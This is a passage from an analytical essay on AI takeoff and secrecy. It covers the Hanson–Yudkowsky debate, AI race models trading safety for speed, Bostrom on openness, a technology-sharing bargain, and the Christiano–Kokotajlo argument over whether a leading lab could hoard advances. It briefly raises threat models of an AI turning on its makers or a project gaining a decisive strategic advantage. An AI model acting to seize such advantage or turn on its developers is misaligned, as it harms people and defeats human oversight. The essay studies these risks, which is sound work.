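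Hanson suggested that rivals could change their incentives by buying shares in each other. He took the idea from a board game, *Imperial*, in which players are bankers and can buy control of a hostile nation instead of fighting it. Suppose that lab A has a new technique. If A keeps it secret, A earns 60 and lab B earns 20, while if A shares it, each earns 45. A will withhold the technique because sharing would reduce its earnings by 15, even though B would gain 25. If each lab owns 40% of the other, A receives 60% of its own profit and 40% of B's, which comes to 44 if it withholds and 45 if it shares. With these numbers, A earns more by sharing once each lab owns more than 37.5% of the other.

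Hanson admitted that such holdings can also make firms more tolerant of inequality, since a firm minds less when a company it partly owns wins. He expected distrust to be the main obstacle to cooperation between projects. Distrust would be a serious obstacle here because a lab with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay its shareholders. Yudkowsky was less interested in these arrangements because he worried mainly about whether an AI would turn on its makers, whoever they were.

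### First movers in earlier revolutions

Hanson based his forecast on history as well as economic theory. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he described human history as a series of long periods of steady growth, separated by sudden jumps to a much faster rate. In two posts from June 2008, he added that the people who started each jump gained less from it than those who started the previous one.

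| Transition | Doubling time afterwards | What those who started it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of humans | About 250,000 years | Almost everything, since other species could not copy human brains |
| Farming | About 900 years | Invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
| Industry | About 15 years | Western Europeans' share of descendants grew less than 2.5-fold |

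The figure for industry is rough. Hanson reasoned in *History of Transition Inequality* that Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and that probably no more than half of people today descend from its inhabitants. A rise from 18% to half would actually be a gain of about 2.8-fold, but the difference hardly matters to the argument.

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave three reasons for the decline in inequality. First, if a first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, then it has spanned fewer and fewer human generations, leaving less time for one group to outbreed another. Second, people have become better at sharing information, which lets groups survive by copying an innovation instead of being displaced by its owners. Third, groups that depend on one another are harder to displace. Britain started the industrial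 revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders. Hanson considered the second and third trends the more robust, and concluded that the next transition would produce only moderate inequality.

Hanson expected takeoff to be broad but still very fast. Growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and his forecast in IEEE Spectrum was that the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by the two historical factors gives a slightly slower range, from three weeks to three months.

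The historical series is weak evidence that no AI developer will dominate. It has only a few cases, and it measures descendants, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is about power. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe gained more in economic output than in population. European states also conquered much of the world, so the industrial revolution may be a worrying precedent. The comparison also depends on which groups today correspond to Britain and to Western Europe. If single firms resemble Britain, a handful of leading developers might pull away from everyone else while staying close to one another.

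A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* raised a different objection, that farming and factories were hard to hide and easy to work out from their results, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. That would reverse the trend Hanson relied on. Hanson accepted that his forecast depended on this point, writing during the debate that he expected worldwide growth unless the new barriers to sharing were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those in farming and industry.

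### How the predictions turned out

In 2023, several people reviewed the debate to see whose predictions had done better. One detailed tally put Hanson slightly ahead, but others disagreed, partly because many of the predictions were vague. The table below covers the clearest ones.

| Question | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hand-entered facts help to build AI? | Yes, quite possibly | No | Large language models did not need them |
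| Which would come first? | Computer copies of human brains | AI that people design | AI that people design |
| How much computing power would AI need? | A great deal | Perhaps no more than a 2008 desktop | A great deal |
| Would designs converge? | Yes | Not soon enough to matter | Most leading models use one design, the transformer |
| Would methods spread? | Yes | Mostly not | They did between human-run labs |
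| Would learned content spread? | Yes, given common standards | Only with great difficulty | Disputed |

The first row refers to Cyc, a project that had spent more than two decades entering common-sense facts into a database, mostly by hand. Hanson admired it, and Yudkowsky thought it nearly worthless. Large language models instead learned from raw text, as Yudkowsky's view implied. But people wrote that text, so AI developers still inherited big chunks of human knowledge, as Hanson had said during the debate they would need to, though they used a method he had dismissed.

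Go was a better example for Yudkowsky. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky cited this as evidence that a program with a good architecture doesn't need centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. A program can also generate unlimited practice at Go by playing itself, which isn't possible in most subjects.

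The high cost of computing led to an industry organised more as Hanson had pictured. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, and they earn money by selling their models to the public. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team might have built an AI on modest hardware and told no one, but a company with millions of customers has to reveal a good deal about what its models can do, even if it keeps its best model for internal use.

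Hanson was also largely right about methods. Because so many developers use transformers, an improvement to the design can help with language, speech and images, and engineers at one company can try ideas from another. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would trade improvements to their own code, and nobody has yet tested that with AIs that redesign themselves. But the diversity of designs that supported his argument in 2008 has mostly disappeared.

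The sharpest dispute in 2023 was over learned content. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and developers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights. Some people took this as proof that the networks stored their knowledge in compatible forms. Others pointed out that averaging works only if the two networks began with the same weights and went through the same early training.

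For example, suppose that two networks both work, but in one the first unit detects cats and the second detects cars, and in the other the reverse is true. If a developer averages them, each unit responds half to cats and half to cars, and the combined network can no longer tell cats from cars. Networks with a common origin avoid this because their corresponding units still detect the same things. Independently trained networks have the problem that Yudkowsky described with the apple.

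Averaging is therefore useful mainly within a family of models. Developers who adapt the same open-weight model can merge their results this way, but frontier companies that each train from scratch can't, even if they all use transformers. Yudkowsky's exception for AIs in one family fits this pattern better than his general claim that even AIs with the same program would struggle.

Developers can also transfer content by training a small network to connect an image model to a text model, or by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to pass on its abilities. Both methods require further training, so they are more like teaching than copying a file. Rival developers may gain little from such exchanges, because their language models have learned from much the same text. In that case, the barrier to exchange does developers little harm and is weak evidence about whether one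 of them will pull ahead.

Yudkowsky's barrier applies to combining what two AIs know, not to copying a whole model. A follower that obtained a leader's complete weights could run the model without any translation, and would therefore catch up with that model at once.

The evidence suggests that methods spread between companies more easily than separately learned content does. This favours a broad takeoff as long as the methods get out. It is less reassuring if developers stop publishing, because shared standards only help a rival use methods it already knows about.

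Hanson changed his mind very little. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he still thought people overestimated the chance of a sudden, concentrated takeoff. He said most innovation consists of many small steps. He pointed to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and to academic citations, where the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total in every field. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That error about timing doesn't show that he was wrong about how local takeoff will be, but experience with slow, human-led research may be a poor guide to what happens once AIs do the research.

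### Selling every innovation and still pulling ahead

Hanson asked why an AI with valuable innovations wouldn't trade them. Even if it did, and nothing stopped other projects from using them, one project could outgrow the others if larger projects produced disproportionately more research.

Suppose one project has four times the computing power of another. Each sells all its innovations at the same price per innovation and spends the income on more computing power. A project's research output is proportional to its size raised to the power *a*, so doubling its size doubles its output if *a* is 1 and more than doubles it if *a* is greater than 1.

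| *a* | Large project's output (small project = 1) | Large project's share of income | Large project's percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | Half the small project's |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | Equal to the small project's |
| 1.5 | 8 | 89% | Twice the small project's |

The large project starts with 80% of the computing power. When *a* is 1.5, it earns 89% of the income, so its share keeps rising even though both projects always have the same methods. When *a* is 0.5, trade helps the small project catch up. Trade in know-how therefore doesn't guarantee a broad takeoff, because a project can use its trading income to build a lead in computing power.

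A large project may have an advantage even if *a* is exactly 1, because separate projects duplicate one another's work. Suppose four small projects each have a quarter of the large project's computing power, and each makes one unit of discoveries while the large project makes 4. If half of each small project's discoveries were common to all four, together they would have only 2.5 units of distinct innovations to sell, compared with the large project's 4.

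Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect either result, depending on how a project uses its extra computing power. He argued that ten thousand researchers working for one year can't match a hundred working for a hundred years, because each generation of ideas builds on the last. Running more copies of the same AI researcher might therefore bring diminishing returns. But a project could also use the computing power to run its researchers faster or to build more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky noted that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. *a* could be well above 1 if AI researchers improved with size in the same way, but it could be below 1 if they spent most of their time waiting for experiments that were equally slow for everyone.

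Hanson usually argues for diminishing returns on the grounds that researchers make the easy discoveries first. This does not show which project would grow fastest if projects traded everything, because they would all have the same discoveries left to make and would all slow down as the problems got harder. Which one grew fastest would depend on how much each could gain from its size.

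## 2013 to 2017: the first AI race models, and later corrections

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far one AI project could get ahead of the others. Other researchers then asked how a close race would affect developers' caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. It concludes that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about each team's capabilities.

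### Trading safety for speed

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

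A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2. Their choices depend on what they know.

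If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by about half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it was going to win anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, and with a larger cut, the loss would exceed the gain.

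If each team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* at half of *c*, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. Half is the best choice when the rival follows the same rule. The rival's score is then half its capability, so it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team with a score of *c* − *s* therefore wins with probability *c* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s* × (*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *c*.

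If all capabilities are public, the teams' choices depend on the gap between their capabilities. The weaker team gains nothing from its rival's success, so it drops every precaution, and its score equals its capability. The stronger team gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

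| Capabilities | Neither team knows any | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.6 and 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when the teams are far apart and more dangerous when two strong teams are close. On average, it raises the risk compared with the private case, in which teams know only their own capabilities. A higher *µ* makes capability matter more and lowers the average risk in both cases, but it raises the ratio of the public risk to the private risk. That ratio is 1.25 with *µ* at 2 and about seven with *µ* at 10, where the risks are 9.7% and 1.3%. In the private case, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, whereas in the public case one is possible whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong.

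The model doesn't specify dates, but a higher score means an earlier finish. Public knowledge raises the winning score from 0.8 to 1.2 for the teams at 1.6 and 1.2, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 for the teams at 1.6 and 0.2. News about where rivals stand can therefore speed up or slow down progress at the frontier, even if nobody learns a new technique.

Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that their result depends on enmity. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams usually raises the risk as well. With five teams instead of two, and the original values of *e* and *µ*, the risk is 60% even if nobody knows any team's capabilities, and about 67% if teams know only their own or if all are public.

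### Races that luck can decide

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that allows for luck. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m* *k*₁) / (exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)).

The number *m* measures how much a lead affects the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each side has a 50% chance, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

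Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners. Under the original rule, two teams with *e* at 1 that know they are equally capable would abandon safety altogether. Under the new rule, each would choose a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 80% when *m* is 10, 50% when it is 4, and zero when it is 2 or less.

As *m* falls, teams that know they are close to their rivals become careful faster than teams that know only their own capability. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. The 2013 warning about public knowledge therefore holds only when small leads tend to decide the race. Luck still matters in some of these races. With *m* at 6, a team wins about two-thirds of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95% of the time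 with a lead of 0.5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take and was spending heavily to speed it up. If AI develops the same way, developers could calm the race by revealing their capabilities early, but doing so close to takeoff would be dangerous because each developer could then see what it must do to win.

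The historical evidence for the calming effect is thin. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest and believable Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But fear of being behind can't explain why the United States kept building after 1961, producing more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

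Both models also assume that safety precautions always slow development. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned this in *Superintelligence 28*, reading-group notes on a book by Bostrom. He argued that customers may prefer careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. To the extent that he is right, a close race is less dangerous than either model implies.

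### From standing to methods

These two models are about secrecy over how capable a team's best system is. Neither includes secrecy over how a team achieved its results, and no team in them ever learns a technique from another.

In the earlier table, revealing the teams' standing moves the race from the column where each team knows only its own capability to the column where all capabilities are public, while sharing methods changes the capabilities themselves and so moves the race to another row. For example, if all capabilities were public and the team at 1.6 taught its rival enough to raise the rival from 0.2 to 1.2, the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 60%.

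Bostrom, who had worked on the 2013 model, examined the sharing of methods in his 2017 paper on openness. He expected that publishing existing methods would speed up progress only slightly in the near term, since so much was already public. He thought openness would matter more because it would narrow the gap between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the frontier.

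With rivals this close, a leader can't pause for long before they catch up (*Agreements Have a Clock* later used this catch-up time as a measure). Bostrom added that a narrow lead also rules out safety measures that make an AI perform worse. He imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AI systems became ten times faster every year, a developer would need a lead of more than two years to use the safe AI and stay in front.

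The number of developers close behind also matters, because a single reckless one is enough to undo the others' restraint. If each has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

However, a narrower gap is not always worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier result from the same line of work, in which a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies but reduces it between milder rivals.

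### Who gains from open methods

Openness also changes which developers are likely to win. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI requires a fixed number of separate ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at a constant rate. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A group of ten finds ideas at ten times the rate, so its chance is about 63%, or 6.6 times as high. If the AI needs five ideas and everyone keeps their methods secret, the group is 6.6⁵, or roughly 13,000, times as likely to find them all.

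If researchers publish every idea and whoever adds the last one wins, the group's advantage is only about tenfold. Keeping methods secret therefore favours large projects far more than their size alone would suggest, unless the AI needs very few ideas. Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed a different effect of size. Here, the large project gains because it does not have to wait for anyone else's discoveries.

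Bostrom worried that openness could help a small group take control. This could happen if computing power is already plentiful and the group makes the final insight that sets off the takeoff. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness favours those who can buy it, mostly existing companies and governments.

Openness about capabilities would also let a government see when it needs to intervene and which project to take over. Publishing code, however, would make a takeover harder, because many people in many countries would already have the technology.

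Bostrom thought developers might get the benefits of openness without the danger it poses close to takeoff if they published early and stopped in time. Methods released long before takeoff would probably have spread by then anyway. But a developer that remains free to stop sharing can't convincingly promise to share advanced AI. That promise is one of the main reasons to want openness, because rivals who believed it would have less reason to hurry.

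He made an exception for safety techniques, which he thought developers should share as long as doing so didn't reveal too much else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that sharing them would signal a wish to avoid a race. However, more openness about AI in general could leave safety researchers behind, because they already publish most of their work and would gain less than other researchers.

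### Sharing in return for restraint

In the models covered so far, a developer that shares its methods gives up some of its lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, describes a bargain in which the leader shares technology and keeps its lead. Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

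The model has two states, one of which starts a few discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research. A discovery brings ordinary benefits, which the states split if both know how to use it. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some point that neither state can predict, a discovery will produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other.

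Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps its last discovery, the transformative one. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

The leader continues its research at the same pace, so the only discoveries lost at the frontier are those the follower might have made after catching up. The follower avoids the cost of research and still gets a growing stock of knowledge, but it gives up any chance of reaching transformative AI first. This form of sharing leads to a more local takeoff because only one state can win.

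The bargain often fails. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Whether the bargain fails in this example depends on how many discoveries separate the states.

| Gap | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
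| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

The bargain fails when the follower is only one discovery behind, because its chance of winning is too good to give up. It also fails when the leader is three or more ahead, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to make concessions to avoid one. With other parameter values, the bargain works across a wider range of gaps. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader may share with a follower that has almost no chance of catching up, just to stop it from causing them.

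Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leading state refused to agree at every size of gap between the two states, because losing was no longer bad enough to make it agree. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, both states do research regardless of the gap.

A leader could offer money instead. *The IAEA Solution* finds that in some cases only money works, but that sharing technology can work in others where the leader can't credibly promise payment. If the follower takes money and stops its research, it falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the follower may refuse from the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

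Stafford and Trager note that a leader could compensate a follower by letting it use a technology without explaining how it works. This falls between sharing the knowledge and paying money, and AI companies already provide such access when they sell use of their models. But like money, access doesn't preserve the follower's ability to build a competing system.

Either side may also cheat. A follower might do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, though Stafford and Trager found that this is not always worthwhile for the follower, particularly if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm. A leader might hide its discoveries. The states can address this by agreeing that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals, but a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing new to share, and the follower can't tell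 bad luck from cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers only partial support. About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons by the early 2000s, and nine have them now. States without the weapons insisted on access to civilian technology before they would sign. But some studies have found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, and historians disagree about whether the United States meant the treaty as a trade. The nuclear powers also made the offer after they had won their race.

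AI developers would find it harder to separate what they share from what they withhold. A country can share a reactor design without sharing a bomb design, but a better training method may improve both a customer-service product and an automated AI researcher. A leader could share only older methods, as the model assumes, provided that they don't help the follower work out the newer ones.

The two sides would also need to know roughly how far apart they are before they could agree to share methods, so a deal can fail if either hides its progress. Automated research would leave them less time to find out. In the example with a gap of two, the leader would lose interest in a deal after just one more discovery.

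## 2018 to 2019: would a leading project hoard its advances or sell them?

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a leader gives technology away to persuade a rival to stop racing. Companies with valuable technology more often sell it and use the money to develop more. In 2019 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, argued about whether a leading AI project could afford to keep its technology to itself.

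### An economy that AI has already changed

The argument grew out of Christiano's forecast that AI would transform the world economy before any one project could dominate it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

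Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so it usually comes first. He also thought that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. A weaker AI should make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year, probably some years before any AI could make it grow by 100%. Whoever built the more powerful system would then face companies and governments that already had AI nearly as good. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

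He thought the best opposing argument was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later went through the argument point by point. Yudkowsky objected that an early system can contain nearly all the technology of a later one and still have almost none of its effect. AlphaGo, for example, added little to existing AI techniques but played Go far better than earlier trends suggested. He also expected regulation to stop weaker AI from speeding up the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if bureaucracy causes most of the delay. He thought the economy would most likely keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly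 killed everyone.

This disagreement about takeoff speed also matters for secrecy, because a developer that refuses to sell its technology gives up much more in a booming economy than in an ordinary one.

### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

In August 2019 Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not the project used it.

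He began with wars between countries, arguing that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

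The leader would also have to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own secret ideas and every published idea, and a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. The leader can stay ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined, because it also uses what the others publish.

Leaks would shrink the lead, but Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. A human spy has to rise through an organisation before learning its most important secrets, and there is a limit to how much better technology can speed that up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

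A leader that stayed six months ahead would have a growing advantage as research sped up. Its systems would be about 19% better than its rivals' if AI performance doubled every two years, and eight times as good if performance doubled every two months.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a modern company could do better, because it has far fewer potential leakers than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

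Readers questioned the historical comparison. One doubted that Germany's 1939 army could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because nobody in 1910 could have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep it going. Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's examples were countries that already made up a large part of the world, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy. The project would have to double roughly 17 times to match the whole. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled the country three years later.

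None of these readers found what Kokotajlo later considered his main mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time, a distinction he illustrated with the example of the two cars.

Suppose the Industrial Revolution produced ten useful ideas a year. A three-year lead would then be worth 30 secret ideas, and the 30-year lead needed for dominance would be worth 300. If research became ten times faster, 30 secret ideas would put the leader only about four months ahead, and it would still need 300 for dominance. The table shows how long the leader would take to collect the other 270 if none of its secrets leaked and its rivals published everything they found. Rivals publish 100 ideas a year in the middle column and 1,000 a year in the last.

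| Share of the leader's new ideas that only it has | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 6.3 years | 8 months |

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument had been wrong, and that a leader would struggle to stay ahead if many projects contributed to progress. But he guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Given the figures in the table, his guess is plausible if research becomes 100 times faster, but doubtful if it becomes only ten times faster.

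### What it costs to sell nothing

In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano had attacked a different part of the argument. He pointed out that companies routinely pay to use one another's private technology, and a project with no sales would have trouble paying. It would also need chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy, which he thought contributed more to AI progress than the insights of a few brilliant people. Projects that sold their technology would earn more and buy more computing power, and a project that hoarded its technology would fall behind.

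Kokotajlo agreed that this would happen in the long run. But he thought investors or a rich parent company could cover a project's losses for about five years, which might be long enough. DeepMind was then costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He expected that a company that seemed close to human-level AI would find investors willing to pay for several years of research.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who joined the discussion, doubted that this could continue in a very fast-growing economy. So much money would go into AI that even Google might be unable to keep up without earning some of it back. Kokotajlo agreed that the companies rich enough to fund a leading project in one year would be poor compared with those funding AI research the next. A project that hoarded its advances might still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the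 funding.

The table below shows the cost of hoarding at different rates of growth. The hoarder's backers give it the same amount every year, while a rival that starts with the same budget grows as fast as the AI sector.

| Growth of the sector | Rival's budget after two years (hoarder = 1) | Rival's budget after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 19% a year (doubling in four years) | 1.41 | 2.4 |
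| 50% a year | 2.25 | 7.6 |
| 100% a year | 4 | 32 |

After two years, a project that hoards its advances is about 10% behind in a sector that grows by 5% a year, and behind by a factor of four in one that doubles every year.

Better methods can make up for a smaller budget. After two years of secrecy, the earlier lab with 3-fold yearly gains has algorithms 2.25 times as efficient as its rivals'. If the sector grows by 5% a year, the lab can do about twice as much with its fixed budget as a rival can with a growing one. If the sector grows by 50% a year, they can do the same amount. If the sector doubles every year, the lab can do just over half as much as the rival.

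A project therefore loses little by hoarding if the AI sector grows as slowly as Yudkowsky expected the whole economy to, and loses a great deal in the kind of boom Christiano expected. However, AI developers' budgets can grow much faster than the world economy. *From AGI to ASI* assumes that spending grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a project on a fixed budget would fall behind by a factor of about six in two years, even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

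Kokotajlo suggested that AI might speed up AI research well before it sped up the economy, which would reduce the pressure to earn money. Wei Dai thought this could work only if progress depended mainly on insights and the leading projects were willing to give up short-term profits. He was unsure about the first condition and thought the second was false.

Backers could also increase their funding every year. An investor who owned shares across the AI sector would get richer as it grew, and could put some of the gains into a project that sold nothing. But the investor would have to keep preferring that project to others that were already making money.

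A government could make the payments compulsory. In Kokotajlo's version, it taxes an economy that is growing quickly on publicly available AI and spends the money on a secret project. If it took 2% of an AI sector worth $1 trillion, the project would have $20 billion a year. Once the sector had doubled twice, the project would have $80 billion a year without selling anything. It could use every published idea as well as its own secret ones, so this arrangement could produce a local takeoff even in a booming economy.

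Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, and could do so more quickly as growth accelerated. He was much more sceptical about companies. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. Governments also face limits, because each can tax only its own economy and others may fund secret projects too.

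Rivals might try to stop a leading project that hoarded its advances by refusing to let it use their technology. Kokotajlo thought they would fail, because a group large enough to outcompete the leader would have too many members to keep secrets from it. Christiano saw no reason to expect the leader to be much better at spying than everyone else. Without that advantage, it would have to pay for other companies' private technology, so it would again need something to sell.

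### Selling the use of a model

A company can also sell the use of a technology while keeping its workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, also from August 2019, Wei Dai proposed a "search engine" model for AI, in which a company sells AI services to pay for its research. He thought a company could fund itself this way throughout a slow takeoff, but probably couldn't live on investors' money for that long. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would obviously sell access whenever they could do so without giving away their secrets.

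Selling access also avoids most of Arrow's problem with selling information, because customers can test a model for as long as they like without learning how to build one.

Selling access could give a leader both the income Christiano thought it needed and the secrecy Kokotajlo thought it wanted. The lab with the 3-fold yearly gains would keep its full 2.25-fold advantage after two years if sales let its budget grow with the sector, even if the sector doubled every year. Christiano's argument therefore gives a leader a strong reason to sell its products but no reason to publish its methods. The extra income would also speed up progress at the frontier, though rivals would still have to rediscover the leader's methods.

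However, selling access can help the leader's rivals. If a model makes AI researchers twice as productive, a rival that buys access speeds up its own research too. Wei Dai suggested forbidding customers to use the services for AI research. That would be hard to enforce, since much of the programming at an AI company resembles programming anywhere else. A leader could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell an older one, but it would then earn less. Rivals may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

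Christiano argued that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could come to dominate the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that any company would get that far, because its success would attract attention, and a government would tax or nationalise it, or competitors would copy it. A company that sells access is more exposed to these risks than one that works in secret, because its customers can see what its models do.

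### What the companies did

The leading American developers have mostly followed the search-engine model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable public models but keep the weights and most of the training methods secret.

OpenAI's finances partly support both sides of the 2019 argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, so sales covered a little under half of its costs. Kokotajlo was right that a leading developer could run large losses for years. OpenAI's loss in that quarter was more than ten times DeepMind's annual loss when he cited it.

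But OpenAI would have needed almost twice as much outside money to spend the same amount without selling anything. The true difference is smaller, because without customers it wouldn't have had to pay for the computing power to serve them. OpenAI's revenue growth also supports Christiano's point about falling behind. A hoarder on a fixed budget would have been competing with a company whose income had nearly tripled in a year, although the world economy was nowhere near doubling in four years.

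Investors could probably support a hoarder for a while even at this level of spending. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It came to about $81 billion, enough to cover costs like OpenAI's for almost a year. But Anthropic already sold its models widely, and investors might have paid much less for shares in a company that planned to sell nothing.

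## 2017 to 2025: from open publication to closed reports

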